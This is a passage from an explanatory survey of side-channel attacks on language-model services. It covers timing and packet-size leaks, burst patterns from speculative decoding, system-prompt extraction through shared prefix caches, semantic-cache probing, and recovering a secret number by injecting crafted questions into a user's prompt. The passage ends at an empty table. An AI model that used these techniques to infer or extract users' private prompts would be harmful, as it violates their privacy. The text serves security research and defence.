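Much of the attack's success comes from the size of the text rather than the number of tokens. A Russian letter takes two bytes, for example, so a Russian translation is conspicuously large. The attack on Tower had a precision of about 70% using only the length ratio, which requires no timing. Adding the token count raised the precision by roughly 12 percentage points.

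An eavesdropper can sometimes identify the language of a reply without knowing its total length. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) had ChatGPT write stories in ten languages through its website. They used only the first 400 packets of each reply, so that its length could not reveal the language. From the sizes and timing of those packets, their classifier identified the language 49% of the time with GPT-4 and 48% with GPT-4o.

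### Longer explanations for some answers

Companies also use language models to sort text into categories, often with a short explanation of each decision. Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to write longer explanations for some answers than for others. When Gemma2-9B, a Google model, judged whether two arguments about the death penalty made the same point, it wrote more when it answered no.

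To exploit this, the observer learns a threshold for the number of tokens and guesses one answer above it and the other below. Longer requests tend to produce longer explanations, so the threshold depends on the size of the request:

threshold = α × request size + β

The team tested 12 tasks that each had two possible answers, such as whether a summary matched a product review. For each task, they chose α and β using 200 requests and tested the attack on another 200. Half of the requests belonged to each category, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

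The prompts included few-shot examples, which are worked examples of the task. With three examples for each answer, all with explanations of similar length, the attack on Gemma2-9B had an average precision of 63% to 67%. The team then used three-sentence explanations for the answer the model already tended to explain at greater length, and one-sentence explanations for the other. The model copied the difference in length, and precision rose to 79%. With only one example for each answer, and the same difference in length, precision was 73%.

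A developer could easily introduce such a difference by accident. The bias shows up in the application's replies to anyone who uses it, so the observer doesn't need to see the examples.

With these uneven examples and exact token counts, the attack averaged 87% precision on GPT-4o across five tasks. Using time instead of token counts, it reached about 75% on both GPT-4o and Gemma2-9B. The paper's claim of more than 70% precision for classification therefore applies to prompts that the team designed to increase the leak. Precision was lower with balanced examples on Gemma2-9B, the only model with published results for them.

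Precision would be much lower if one answer were uncommon, as with rare subjects. Zhang and colleagues mention medical diagnosis as a possible target but didn't test it. If only one patient in 100 had a disease, and an attack was right 75% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, only 3% of the patients it flagged would have the disease.

An on-path observer might not need timing for this attack, because the size of an unpadded reply measures an explanation's length more directly and doesn't change when the server is busy. Timing is more useful when a service pads its replies, or when the attacker can't see the traffic.

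### What researchers have found since

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, studied an attacker who sees no traffic but rents one GPU, a processor that runs AI models, in a server where the victim uses another. Both GPUs use the server's main memory, so the attacker's memory reads slow down while the victim's model is generating text. The attacker can infer the length of the reply from how long the slowdown lasts.

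When the researchers fixed the reply lengths, the attack ranked the replies by length almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model could stop on its own. These figures exclude cases in which the attacker could not tell where one reply ended and the next began. The complete attack worked in six of nine new runs of the three larger models.

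The same signal sometimes revealed whether the model had refused a request, since refusals can be much shorter than answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for refusals and answers, was 95.5% for a small Qwen model. For a larger one it was 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed. A Mistral model, which refused only two of 22 forbidden requests, gave no signal.

The attack also needs unusual conditions. The victim's model must write steadily to main memory, and requests must be at least a couple of seconds apart. The researchers detected no leak from a common production set-up that wrote to memory in short bursts.

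Length may reveal other information in the context. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models a secret digit, told them not to reveal it, and then sent them ordinary user requests. A classifier that used only the length of the replies identified the digit 22.5% to 68.8% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 10% by chance. Removing every digit from the replies made little difference. However, the researchers had the text of the replies and did not test whether the classifier would still work with a network observer's imperfect estimates of length.

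Total length is much less informative than a full trace. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, a reply's volume alone identified the prompt's type, out of six, 37.1% of the time, compared with 67.4% for all the reply's features. Leaving volume out of the full set made almost no difference, because the sizes and timing of the packets already contained nearly everything the total could reveal.

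### Making replies the same length

One defence is to ask the model for a reply of fixed length. Zhang and colleagues changed "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" in three tasks where the attack had worked especially well. With GPT-4o, the attack's precision fell from 88.2% to 61.9%. With Gemma2-9B, they reported a slight increase, from 79.3% to 80.3%.

The starting figure for Gemma2-9B, 79.3%, looks wrong. It matches the average precision for all 12 tasks in the paper's detailed results, where the same three tasks average 86.7%. The instruction may therefore have lowered precision by about 6 percentage points, and the attack would still be highly effective.

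Language models are not good at controlling how much they write. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tested three small models and found that their errors grew with the requested length. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) proposes having the model write a countdown as it generates text. But even an exact word count doesn't determine the number of tokens, because some words split into more tokens than others.

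Developers can also choose few-shot examples that counter the model's bias. This reduced the average precision for Gemma2-9B to 55%, close to chance, but it was still 75% on one task. A developer would have to measure the bias in each task before trying to correct it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest delaying and padding every translation to match the longest one expected. They estimate that the delay would make Tower's replies take 93% longer on average, because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the other languages. For M2M100 and MBart50, the increase would be about 13%. Hiding the size of the text would require 67% more data for Tower and 108% more for the other two.

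A tokenizer that averaged the same number of bytes per token in every language would remove part of the signal without these delays. Nobody has tested this as a defence, and balancing the languages is difficult. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes an attempt to improve the tokenizer's performance on 44 languages without enlarging its vocabulary. The new version beat GPT-4o's tokenizer on 33 more languages but lost its advantage on eight others. Even a perfectly balanced tokenizer would leave the size of the translation visible.

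### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models generate text to work through a problem before they answer. Most major providers hide this text but charge for its tokens, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). At 0.02 seconds per token, 2,000 hidden tokens would delay the answer by 40 seconds.

If the service streams the answer but sends nothing while the model reasons, an observer could estimate the number of hidden reasoning tokens from the initial wait. If everything arrives at once, the total time combines the reasoning and the answer. A short explanation could then take as long as a long one if the model reasoned for longer, making it harder to infer a classification from time alone.

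No published studies appear to measure how well an observer could infer the difficulty or kind of question from this delay. Researchers have studied how the amount of reasoning relates to difficulty, but without observing network traffic. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark, found that token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty. This was an average over many models and settings, so it doesn't show how much an observer could learn from a single delay.

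Other results suggest that the delay would be an unreliable guide to a question's difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models reasoned for longer as puzzles became more complex, but reasoned less once the puzzles became too hard for them. A short wait could therefore mean that a question was very easy or nearly impossible. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), the length of the reasoning was no longer related to a maze's complexity when the mazes were unlike those in the training data.

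An observer may also be unable to tell when the reasoning ends. *SkillWatermark*, which examined the encrypted traffic of AI agents, found that traffic patterns alone were not enough to distinguish the reasoning from the answer. Web searches were easier to recognise because they produced a characteristic delay.

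## Bursts and pauses caused by speculative decoding

An observer can estimate a reply's length from its duration only if the model takes about the same time to produce each token. Speculative decoding makes this time vary, because the model can produce several tokens in one step where the text is predictable but only one where it isn't. The reply then arrives in small bursts separated by pauses, and the pattern depends on what the model is writing.

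Speculative decoding is widely used. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses it for the AI Overviews in its search engine and for its Gemma 4 models. Popular programs for running models, including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, have it built in.

### From guesses to bursts

A large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one, because it processes them in parallel. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use this to speed up decode. Each step works as follows:

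1. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens.
2. The main model calculates, in a single run, how likely it would have been to write each of them.
3. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and discards the rest.
4. It adds one token of its own, either to replace the rejected guess or, if it kept them all, to continue the text.

If the draft model gave a token x the probability q(x) and the main model gives it p(x), the main model keeps x with probability min(1, p(x) / q(x)). It therefore always keeps a token if it gives that token at least as high a probability as the draft model did. If the draft model gave a token a probability of 60% and the main model gives it 15%, the main model keeps it one time in four. Leviathan and colleagues prove that, with a suitable rule for choosing replacements, the text has exactly the same probabilities as if the main model had written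 it alone, so only the timing changes.

The table shows an invented example with three guesses per step, assuming that each word is one token.

| Step | Guesses | Tokens sent | Number of tokens | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "If you have" | "If the" | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | " pain gets worse" | " rash" | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | " spreads, call" | " spreads, see" | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | " a doctor." | " a dermatologist" | 2 | 16 |
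| 5 | " as soon as" | " as soon as possible" | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | " for advice." | "." | 1 | 1 |

The main model writes 13 tokens in six runs, producing bursts of 2, 1, 3, 2, 4 and 1. The largest burst comes from the stock phrase at the end. The less predictable word "rash" arrives alone.

If every guess has the same independent chance α of surviving, and the draft model makes γ guesses per step, the average number of tokens per step is:

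(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With three guesses, this gives about 3.0 tokens when α is 80% and 1.4 when it is 30%. In real text, α changes from one phrase to the next, which creates the leak.

An observer can recover the pattern by counting the packets that arrive almost together. If one packet holds a whole group of tokens, as with DeepSeek's API, the observer can work out the number of tokens from the packet's size. This is less reliable if the tokens don't each come with a fixed amount of formatting. In the example, the two tokens in step 4 take up more space than the three in step 3.

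The main model can also draft tokens itself through multi-token prediction, in which an extra component predicts tokens beyond the next one. To make its first guess, this component combines the main model's internal representation of the text with the current token (vLLM, 2026). The main model then checks the guesses as before, so the reply arrives in similar groups. DeepSeek uses multi-token prediction, which is consistent with the groups of one to three tokens in its traffic.

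Leviathan and colleagues also suggest drafting tokens by copying them from the context, which suits requests such as rewriting a story with a new ending. A service that did this would tend to send large groups of tokens wherever the reply repeated the user's text, so an observer might be able to tell which parts the model had changed.

### Can an observer tell two prompts apart?

Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) define the security of a streaming service through indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography. In the usual form of such a test, the observer chooses two prompts. The service answers one of them, picked by the toss of a coin, and the observer has to guess which from the encrypted trace. Cryptographers often measure success as an advantage over guessing:

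advantage = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1

An observer who is right half the time has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A service passes only if no realistic observer has an advantage noticeably above 0 for any pair of prompts.

This standard is very strict because the observer could choose one prompt that asks for a single word and another that asks for an essay, then tell them apart by the length of the reply. A service may therefore fail it while revealing little about ordinary conversations, but passing would protect every prompt, including those nobody had thought to test.

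Soleimani and colleagues also built an attack that infers token sizes and whether the server used a speed-up such as speculative decoding to produce the tokens. They used it to infer private attributes of users in medical and financial applications, and it was right 71% to 92% of the time on a vLLM service and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than chance for an attribute with two possible values, but five times better than chance for one with ten.

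They also found that defences which hid more of the signal made the service less responsive or used more bandwidth.

### Inferring topics from timing

A few months earlier, in October 2024, Carlini and Nasr published a similar two-prompt experiment. One prompt asked for the first 50 numbers in order, which are easy to guess, and the other for 50 random numbers. The researchers ran open models with five speed-up methods, including speculative decoding, and recorded only the delays between packets. They limited every reply to 150 tokens so that its length couldn't reveal the prompt. After training on 100 replies to each prompt, their classifier was right nearly every time with all five methods.

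They then trained a classifier to distinguish requests for medical advice from requests for coding help, and tested it on a separate set of conversations. After eight follow-up messages from a simulated user, it was right 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the method.

Carlini and Nasr first checked whether commercial models produced predictable text faster. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests at the same speed. The preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo from the following winter were about 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy requests. Because OpenAI hadn't disclosed its methods, Carlini and Nasr could conclude only that the speed now depended on the text.

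On GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable OpenAI model tested, the classifier told the two number prompts apart 94.7% of the time, an advantage of 0.89. The delays looked alike for roughly the first 50 tokens. After that, the ordered numbers arrived in a repeating pattern of one slow token followed by two fast ones, while the timing of the random numbers stayed the same.

Claude 3 Opus initially seemed much safer, with the attack succeeding 60% of the time. The server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the delays between packets didn't match the delays between tokens. But each token came with about 150 bytes of formatting, so the researchers could estimate the number of tokens in a packet from its size. This correction raised the attack's success rate to 100%.

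In the last passive test, on ChatGPT's website, the researchers combined timing with packet sizes. From a single reply, their classifier distinguished medical questions from programming questions 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o (chance is 50%). The test had only 40 questions, each repeated 20 times, and the paper doesn't specify whether the classifier had been trained on recordings of the same questions. If it had, the results would be weaker evidence that it works on new questions.

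### Recovering a secret number

Carlini and Nasr also studied an attacker who can add text to a user's prompt but can't read the prompt or the reply. In their example, a company's research tool wraps the user's private question in a template and sends it from the user's device to another company's model. The tool's maker controls the template and can measure how long the reply takes.

In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker knows that the prompt is one of 1,000 questions. The researchers added 100 different instructions to it, such as "speak like a pirate when answering", and combined the timing evidence from all the replies. This identified the prompt every time with each of the five speed-up methods.

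The other version recovers a number that the attacker couldn't list in advance so easily. It relies on questions that the main model can answer but the draft model can't. Suppose the prompt contains a secret number, and the attacker adds a question about whether its first digit is 7. The researchers found a wording to which the draft model always answered "no":

- If the first digit isn't 7, the main model agrees with the draft. It keeps "no" and possibly some of the guesses after it, so the second token arrives quickly.
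- If the first digit is 7, the main model rejects "no" and replaces it with "yes". It also discards the later guesses, so the second token has to wait for another step.

The delay before the second token therefore reveals the answer. A plain question, "Is the first digit in the number X?", worked only 56.2% of the time, because both models usually understood it. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the question, kept the versions that worked best and repeated the process ten times. One resulting question, "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit? Yes or no?", worked 97.2% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter main model. With a 70-billion-parameter main model and a 7-billion-parameter draft model, the best question worked 99.3% of the time.

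The attacker needs several questions for each digit, so errors add up. If each answer is right 97.2% of the time and errors are independent, the attacker can test all nine possible first digits without a mistake about 77% of the time (0.972⁹). Carlini and Nasr acknowledge that the attack sometimes gets a digit wrong, but it can still narrow the possibilities to a list short enough for the simpler attack.

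The paper's abstract mentions phone numbers and credit card numbers as possible targets, but the experiment used invented numbers between 1 and 1,000, on models the researchers ran themselves. Recovering a 16-digit card number would require many more correct answers in a row, and the attacker would have to make the user's device send every question.

### Fingerprinting medical questions

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* tests an observer who uses the size of each group instead of its timing. The researchers imagined a medical chatbot that answers a fixed list of 50 questions, such as "What causes Shingles?" They recorded up to 30 replies to each question and used them to train a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote. They tested it on five new replies per question, where random guesses would be right 2% of the time.

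The table shows the highest accuracy for four ways of drafting. Replies to the same question vary more at the higher temperature.

| Method | Source of the guesses | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of existing text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Short sequences saved while the model writes | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The main model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

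REST was the easiest to attack because its guesses came from a fixed store and were often correct, which made the pattern more stable. The attack worked about as well when all 50 questions began with "What are the symptoms of", so the classifier was detecting differences between the answers about each disease, not just between kinds of question.

These results are for an observer who knows the exact wording of every question the user might ask. When the researchers had ChatGPT rephrase the test questions, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 18.8% for LADE.

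In a harder test, they trained the classifier on questions about a separate list of 50 common diseases. A guess counted as correct if a language model judged the guessed disease and the real one to have similar symptoms. The success rate was 35% to 36% for REST and 23% to 25% for the other two, compared with 6% for picking a disease from the list at random. This suggests the pattern carries some information about the subject, but an observer would usually be wrong about any particular user.

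The EAGLE test came closest to real conditions. The researchers ran Llama 3 8B with vLLM on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user's computer. The highest accuracy on vLLM was 77.6%. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a 2026 survey, reports "over 90% accuracy" for the attack on production vLLM deployments, but the figures above 90% come from research prototypes of the other three methods.

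### Extracting the text used for drafting

A drafting method that retrieves text can also leak the contents of its store to an ordinary user who sees which tokens of the reply arrive together. One such method, REST, searches its store for a passage that matches the latest words and uses the continuation as its guess. If several tokens arrive together, all but the last must have come from the store, since the main model adds the last one itself.

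The researchers tested three kinds of prompt on a store of 120,000 public ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how many different sequences each kind extracted.

| Prompt | After 20 minutes | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write random paragraphs | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Write paragraphs using common words | 31,000 | 190,000 |
| Continue sequences already extracted | 35,000 | 200,000 |

The best method recovered more than 25 tokens a second. The experiment counted fragments but didn't measure how much private information they would contain or whether an attacker could join them into complete documents. An operator can prevent harm from this leak by putting only public text in the store.

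A user can also discover how a company has configured its drafting. LADE's most important setting limits how many tokens it can produce in a step. The researchers asked the model to repeat the letter A 60 times. This output is so predictable that the groups of tokens soon reached their maximum size, which revealed the setting.

### Why equal-sized tokens still leak

If a service pads each token to 32 bytes to hide its length, the groups in the example about the rash measure 64, 32, 96, 64, 128 and 32 bytes, plus any fixed overhead. An observer who subtracts the overhead and divides by 32 gets the exact number of tokens in each group, which is the burst pattern.

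*When Speculation Spills Secrets* reports that its attack remained more than 50% accurate under this defence, but some of its detailed results are lower. At a temperature of 0.3, accuracy was about 80% for BiLD but only 40% to 50% for LADE. At 1.0, it fell to about 30% for BiLD and 20% for LADE. All of these are far above the 2% expected by chance, so the defence does not stop the leak.

Padding the tokens to equal length roughly halved LADE's accuracy at the lower temperature, so much of the original 91.6% must have come from token lengths rather than speculative decoding. Without padding, a packet's size depends on the lengths of its tokens as well as their number. For LADE, the correlation between packet size and token count was 0.75, so the count explained only a little over half of the variation in size.

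To hide the pattern completely, a service has to pad every group to the size of the largest possible one. The researchers padded each group to 1,024 bytes, which reduced the attack's accuracy to about chance but multiplied token data by 230.

### Grouping tokens across steps

Another remedy is to hold back the tokens from several steps and send them together. With three steps per message, token counts of 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 1 become 6 and 7. The observer can no longer see which step produced four tokens, and the totals vary proportionally less than the original counts.

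The next table shows the lowest accuracy the researchers measured after grouping up to 20 steps, at a temperature of 0.8.

| Method | Known questions, no grouping | Known questions, grouped | Rephrased questions, no grouping | Rephrased questions, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 52% | 40% | 17.6% |
| LADE | 65% | 9.2% | 14% | 5.2% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 11.2% | 20% | 4% |

Grouping tokens over 20 steps works well for LADE and BiLD, but with REST the observer could still identify a known question about half the time. A reply full of stock phrases produces more tokens in 20 steps than an unpredictable one, so the totals still reveal something about the reply.

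Unlike padding, grouping adds no data, but it makes the text appear less smoothly. The wait between updates grows in proportion to the number of steps grouped. If a step takes 0.05 seconds, grouping 20 of them means that new text appears once a second. Grouping all the steps in a reply would mean not streaming it.

The researchers also propose spreading a group's tokens evenly over the time until the next step. The server would have to limit how many it sent in each interval and carry the rest over, because otherwise the observer could count the tokens. The researchers didn't test this, and they expect it to slow some replies.

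### Where the signal fails

Timing is fragile because every delay on the network or the server changes it. In the vLLM experiment, a classifier that, like Carlini and Nasr's, used only the time between packets identified 14.4% of the questions at best, compared with 77.6% for one that used packet sizes. Under a simulated busy server, the timing classifier's accuracy fell to 6.4%, while the size classifier's didn't change.

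That comparison favours sizes somewhat more than a test on a real busy server would. The researchers had modified vLLM to send each token in its own packet, and reconstructed the groups by adding up packets that arrived within 0.055 seconds of each other. Large enough delays could split a group or merge two neighbouring ones. The results for sizes are identical with and without the simulated load, to the decimal place and at every temperature, which suggests that the simulation did not affect the grouping.

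A heavily used server may behave differently in other ways. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier measurements of the method's speed for using research prototypes and processing unrealistically few requests at once. The fingerprinting tests on REST, LADE and BiLD also used prototypes. Speculative decoding saves less time when a server handles many requests together, so an operator might make fewer guesses per step. A classifier trained on the old pattern would then become less accurate.

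Changes to a service can have the same effect. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day and tested them over the following month. The attack stayed effective on two Claude 3 models. On GPT-4 it slowly got worse, and on GPT-3.5 it suddenly fell to chance after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. An observer would need to keep collecting new training data.

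Some services group tokens in a way that reveals almost nothing. *NetEcho* tested a classifier that chose among ten subjects using only the number of tokens per group. It was right 73% of the time on medical conversations with DeepSeek's API and 54% of the time on legal ones. With GPT-4o's API, which sends tokens in nearly uniform pairs, it was right 11% and 10% of the time, about chance. OpenAI may have regrouped the tokens on purpose or as a by-product of another optimisation.

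NetEcho notes that this conflicts with Soleimani and colleagues' successful attack on ChatGPT. Both results could be right, since OpenAI may have changed its traffic between the experiments, and the earlier attack also used token sizes. Token sizes were still informative in NetEcho's tests of GPT-4o's API, where adding the average number of characters per token raised accuracy to 73% for medical conversations and 81% for legal ones.

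## The delay before the first token

The delay before a reply starts depends mostly on the text the model has to process, not on the text it then writes. An on-path observer can use this delay to estimate the length of the context, and a co-tenant can use it to check whether another customer recently sent a particular text.

### What the delay contains

The time to first token includes the journey across the network, any wait in the server's queue, and prefill. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, model the server's work as a fixed cost a plus a cost b for each token of context. If the context has L tokens and the prefix cache already holds results for the first k, the delay is roughly:

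time to first token = network + queue + a + b × (L − k)

If the network, the queue and the fixed overhead add up to 0.3 seconds and each token takes 0.05 milliseconds to process, a new context of 10,000 tokens produces a delay of 0.8 seconds. An observer who knows these figures can calculate the context's length from the delay. If the queue takes 0.2 seconds longer than usual, the estimate will be 4,000 tokens too high. The observer can therefore tell a short question from a long report, but not a question of 20 words from one of 200.

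For very long contexts, the delay grows faster than linearly, because the model has to compare each token with all the earlier ones. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search*, measured the delay for seven models on a Mac Studio. When the context grew by half, from about 65,000 to 98,000 tokens, the delay became 2.4 to 2.8 times as long.

The observer also has to know the model and the hardware. In the same tests, a Qwen model on the Mac took about 19 seconds to complete a short reply to a 65,000-token prompt. A Gemma model on two A100 GPUs took the same time for a prompt twice as long.

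Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut sent one request at a time to machines with no other users. Delays on commercial services vary much more. Norgren (2026), in *Attention Once Is All You Need*, timed short replies as the context grew from about 2,600 to 14,800 tokens. A vLLM server with no other customers took between 80 and 194 milliseconds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took between 697 and 1,590 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 213, nearly twice the gap between vLLM's fastest and slowest times. The models differ and each was measured only 15 times, but a busy service's normal variation could easily hide the delay added by several thousand tokens.

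Caching hides the length more thoroughly. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) sent commercial services requests of 200 to 2,000 tokens. The delay grew almost in proportion to the length of new text but did not change with the length of text already in the cache. Replies in a session with a long history can therefore start as quickly as those in a new session. If the cached results expire while the user takes a break, the next reply should start more slowly, and the observer could use that delay to estimate the full length.

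### How a shared cache confirms a guess

A prefix cache stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token in a prompt. These results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts have identical results up to the first token where they differ. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cached prompt, "The quick brown fox jumps". "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the results for the first four words, but "A quick brown fox jumps" can't reuse any, because the one word that differs comes first.

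An attacker who shares a cache with other users can test a guess by sending it as a prompt. A fast first token (a cache hit) means that somebody recently sent the same beginning. A slow one (a miss) means that nobody did, or that the cached results have expired. The attacker doesn't learn who sent the text unless the text itself includes a name.

Long texts are the easiest to detect. Song and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 needs at least 0.045 milliseconds to process a token, while loading its stored results takes less than a hundredth of that time. The difference for one token would be too small to notice amid ordinary network variation, but for 5,000 tokens it's over 0.2 seconds.

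This makes the attack well suited to documents that the attacker already has. Song and colleagues built a document summariser on DeepSeek's commercial service that sent all users' requests through the developer's account, as is common in such applications. The attacker had 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and wanted to know which the victim had uploaded. The attacker counted any reply that started within two seconds as a hit, which identified 89% of the uploaded documents and wrongly flagged 5% when the victim had uploaded other files.

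In this test the victim had uploaded half of the attacker's documents. If the victim had uploaded only one, the same error rate would produce about ten false alarms. Even so, a short list of the company reports that an investment firm might be analysing could be valuable to a competitor.

### Recovering a prompt piece by piece

An attacker who doesn't have the full text can try to guess what follows a known beginning. Suppose a victim's request is "Patient has chronic asthma", each word is one token, and the cache can match single tokens. The attacker knows the first two words because the application adds them to every request.

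| Attacker's request | First token | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Patient has severe" | Slow | The third word isn't "severe" |
| "Patient has chronic" | Fast | The third word is "chronic" |
| "Patient has chronic pain" | Slow | The fourth word isn't "pain" |
| "Patient has chronic asthma" | Fast | The fourth word is "asthma" |

Each hit confirms one word before the attacker moves on, so the guesses needed for each word add up instead of multiplying. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, blindly guessing two words one at a time would take about 50,000 requests per word, or 100,000 in total. Guessing both at once would take about five billion. A language model that suggests likely words first can reduce the number much further.

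The main difficulty is that the attacker's own guesses also enter the cache. After the attacker sends "Patient has chronic pain" once, sending it again produces a hit whatever the victim wrote. The attacker therefore can't repeat a measurement to average out the noise without first clearing the cache, which also removes the victim's text.

Song and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking system prompts, the standing instructions that an application adds to every user's message. Their attacker clears the cache by sending irrelevant requests, then sends the application an ordinary message, which puts the system prompt back in the cache. An attacker can't restore another user's private question this way.

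In a test over a local network against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack recognised 88% of single-token hits with one measurement and 99% with ten. The share of misses it wrongly flagged as hits fell from 10% to 0.3%. The attack used a smaller Llama model, trained on similar system prompts, to predict the next token.

Each recovered token took 5.57 guesses and 111 queries on average. Each guess took 20 queries because the attacker timed it ten times, each time alongside a prompt that was certain to miss the cache. These figures seem to exclude the requests used to clear the cache. Clearing it took about five seconds each time. If the attacker has to clear it before each of the ten comparisons for every guess, recovering one token takes more than four and a half minutes.

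Even for the most successful 100 of the 200 system prompts, the attack recovered an average of only 11.6 tokens. The reported success rate of 89% doesn't mean that it recovered 89% of each prompt. The longest result had 81 tokens and took 10,260 queries. The search stopped on a prompt if 80 guesses failed to find the next token.

Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts from commercial services but couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token. They thought an earlier version of Song and colleagues' attack was unlikely to threaten real services, partly because it ran without network delays and needed more than 200 measurements per token. The later version needs about half as many but hasn't recovered a prompt token by token over the internet.

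### Guessing one field at a time

Many systems store results in blocks, and the attacker has to match a whole block. vLLM's blocks hold 16 tokens in the published tests, and *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists block sizes of 64 for DeepSeek and 128 for OpenAI. If a 128-token block begins with 120 tokens of a known template, the attacker still has to guess the other eight all at once.

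Forms make this easier because each field has a limited number of likely answers. Zheng and colleagues built a medical application that inserted a user's age, gender, medical history, symptoms, duration of illness and type of question into a fixed prompt. The attacker guesses one field, keeps the answer that produces a hit, and uses it to predict the next. For example, a user's age and gender make some diseases more likely.

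In an 800-token prompt, each matching block of 16 tokens saves about 2% of the prefill time. After 600 practice measurements, the attacker's software worked out the exact number of matching blocks 86% of the time and detected matching fields 97% of the time.

The team trained several guessing methods on real conversations between patients and doctors. The table shows how often each method recovered the disease and the complete form, first without limits and then with limits of five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and a 250,000-token cache.

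| Guessing method | Disease, no limits | Disease, with limits | Complete form, no limits | Complete form, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from training data | 60.0% | 45.5% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| Simple statistical model (naive Bayes) | 59.0% | 54.0% | 26.5% | 12.5% |
| Word-by-word probabilities | 67.5% | 62.0% | 49.0% | 9.5% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 54.0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

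The limits made it much harder to recover a complete form, but they did little to keep the patient's disease secret. With no limits, the word-by-word method took about 500,000 attempts per form on average, far more than an attacker could make in five minutes. Finding the disease alone was much quicker, and for many patients the disease would be the most sensitive part of the form.

The attacker and victims used the same local server, so the attack wasn't hindered by internet delays or by a service that sends customers to different machines.

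### Using the order of replies

An attacker can check a guess on some servers without measuring tiny differences in time. *I Know What You Asked*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), introduced an attack called PromptPeek, which exploits an SGLang scheduling rule that puts the waiting requests that match the most cached text first. An attacker can send many guesses together and see which reply comes back early. Song and colleagues point out that their own attack, unlike PromptPeek, doesn't depend on this rule.

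In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies understated the risk because their attacks used so many queries. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to make better guesses, especially of hard-to-predict specialised terms. When Yan and Zhang tested OptiLeak on three models, it found 24% to 29% of sensitive tokens within 100 guesses and 68% to 82% within 10,000.

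These tests favoured the attacker. The server handled one request at a time, and the researchers sent only the group of up to 50 guesses that included the right answer. A real attacker would first have to send every group of more likely guesses.

### Matching by meaning

A semantic cache stores complete answers and reuses them for questions with similar meanings. It turns each question into an embedding and returns the stored answer to an earlier question if the similarity between their embeddings exceeds a threshold. "Give me suggestions for a comedy movie" and "recommend a comedy movie" could get the same answer, although a prefix cache would find no match between them.

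This makes guessing easier because the attacker doesn't need the victim's exact words, and because a hit skips the model, so the reply arrives in milliseconds instead of seconds. But a match is weaker evidence, because the victim may have asked a slightly different question.

Zheng and colleagues tested a semantic cache with legal questions in 13 areas of law. They could always tell cache hits from misses. The share of their guesses that matched the victim's question ranged from 43% for infringement to 100% for traffic accidents and two other areas.

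Song and colleagues tried to detect whether a user had asked about a named person with a particular illness. They detected 81.4% of such requests with a single guess and 95.4% with five differently worded guesses. With five guesses, the false positive rate averaged 5.6%, but that average included many unrelated requests. When the user had asked about the same person with a different illness, the attack wrongly reported a match 15.2% of the time.

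They suggest replacing names, email addresses and other personal details with placeholders before searching the cache. This took about 6 milliseconds per request, or 4% of the time a cache hit takes. They didn't test how well it stopped the attack. It should make it harder to connect an illness to a named person, but a hit could still reveal that somebody had asked about the illness.

### Which services shared their caches

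In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested whether 17 commercial providers were vulnerable. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. One account, the "victim", sent a prompt up to 25 times. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers recorded the delay. They compared 250 of these delays with 250 for completely new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

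| Result from timing | Services |
|---|---|
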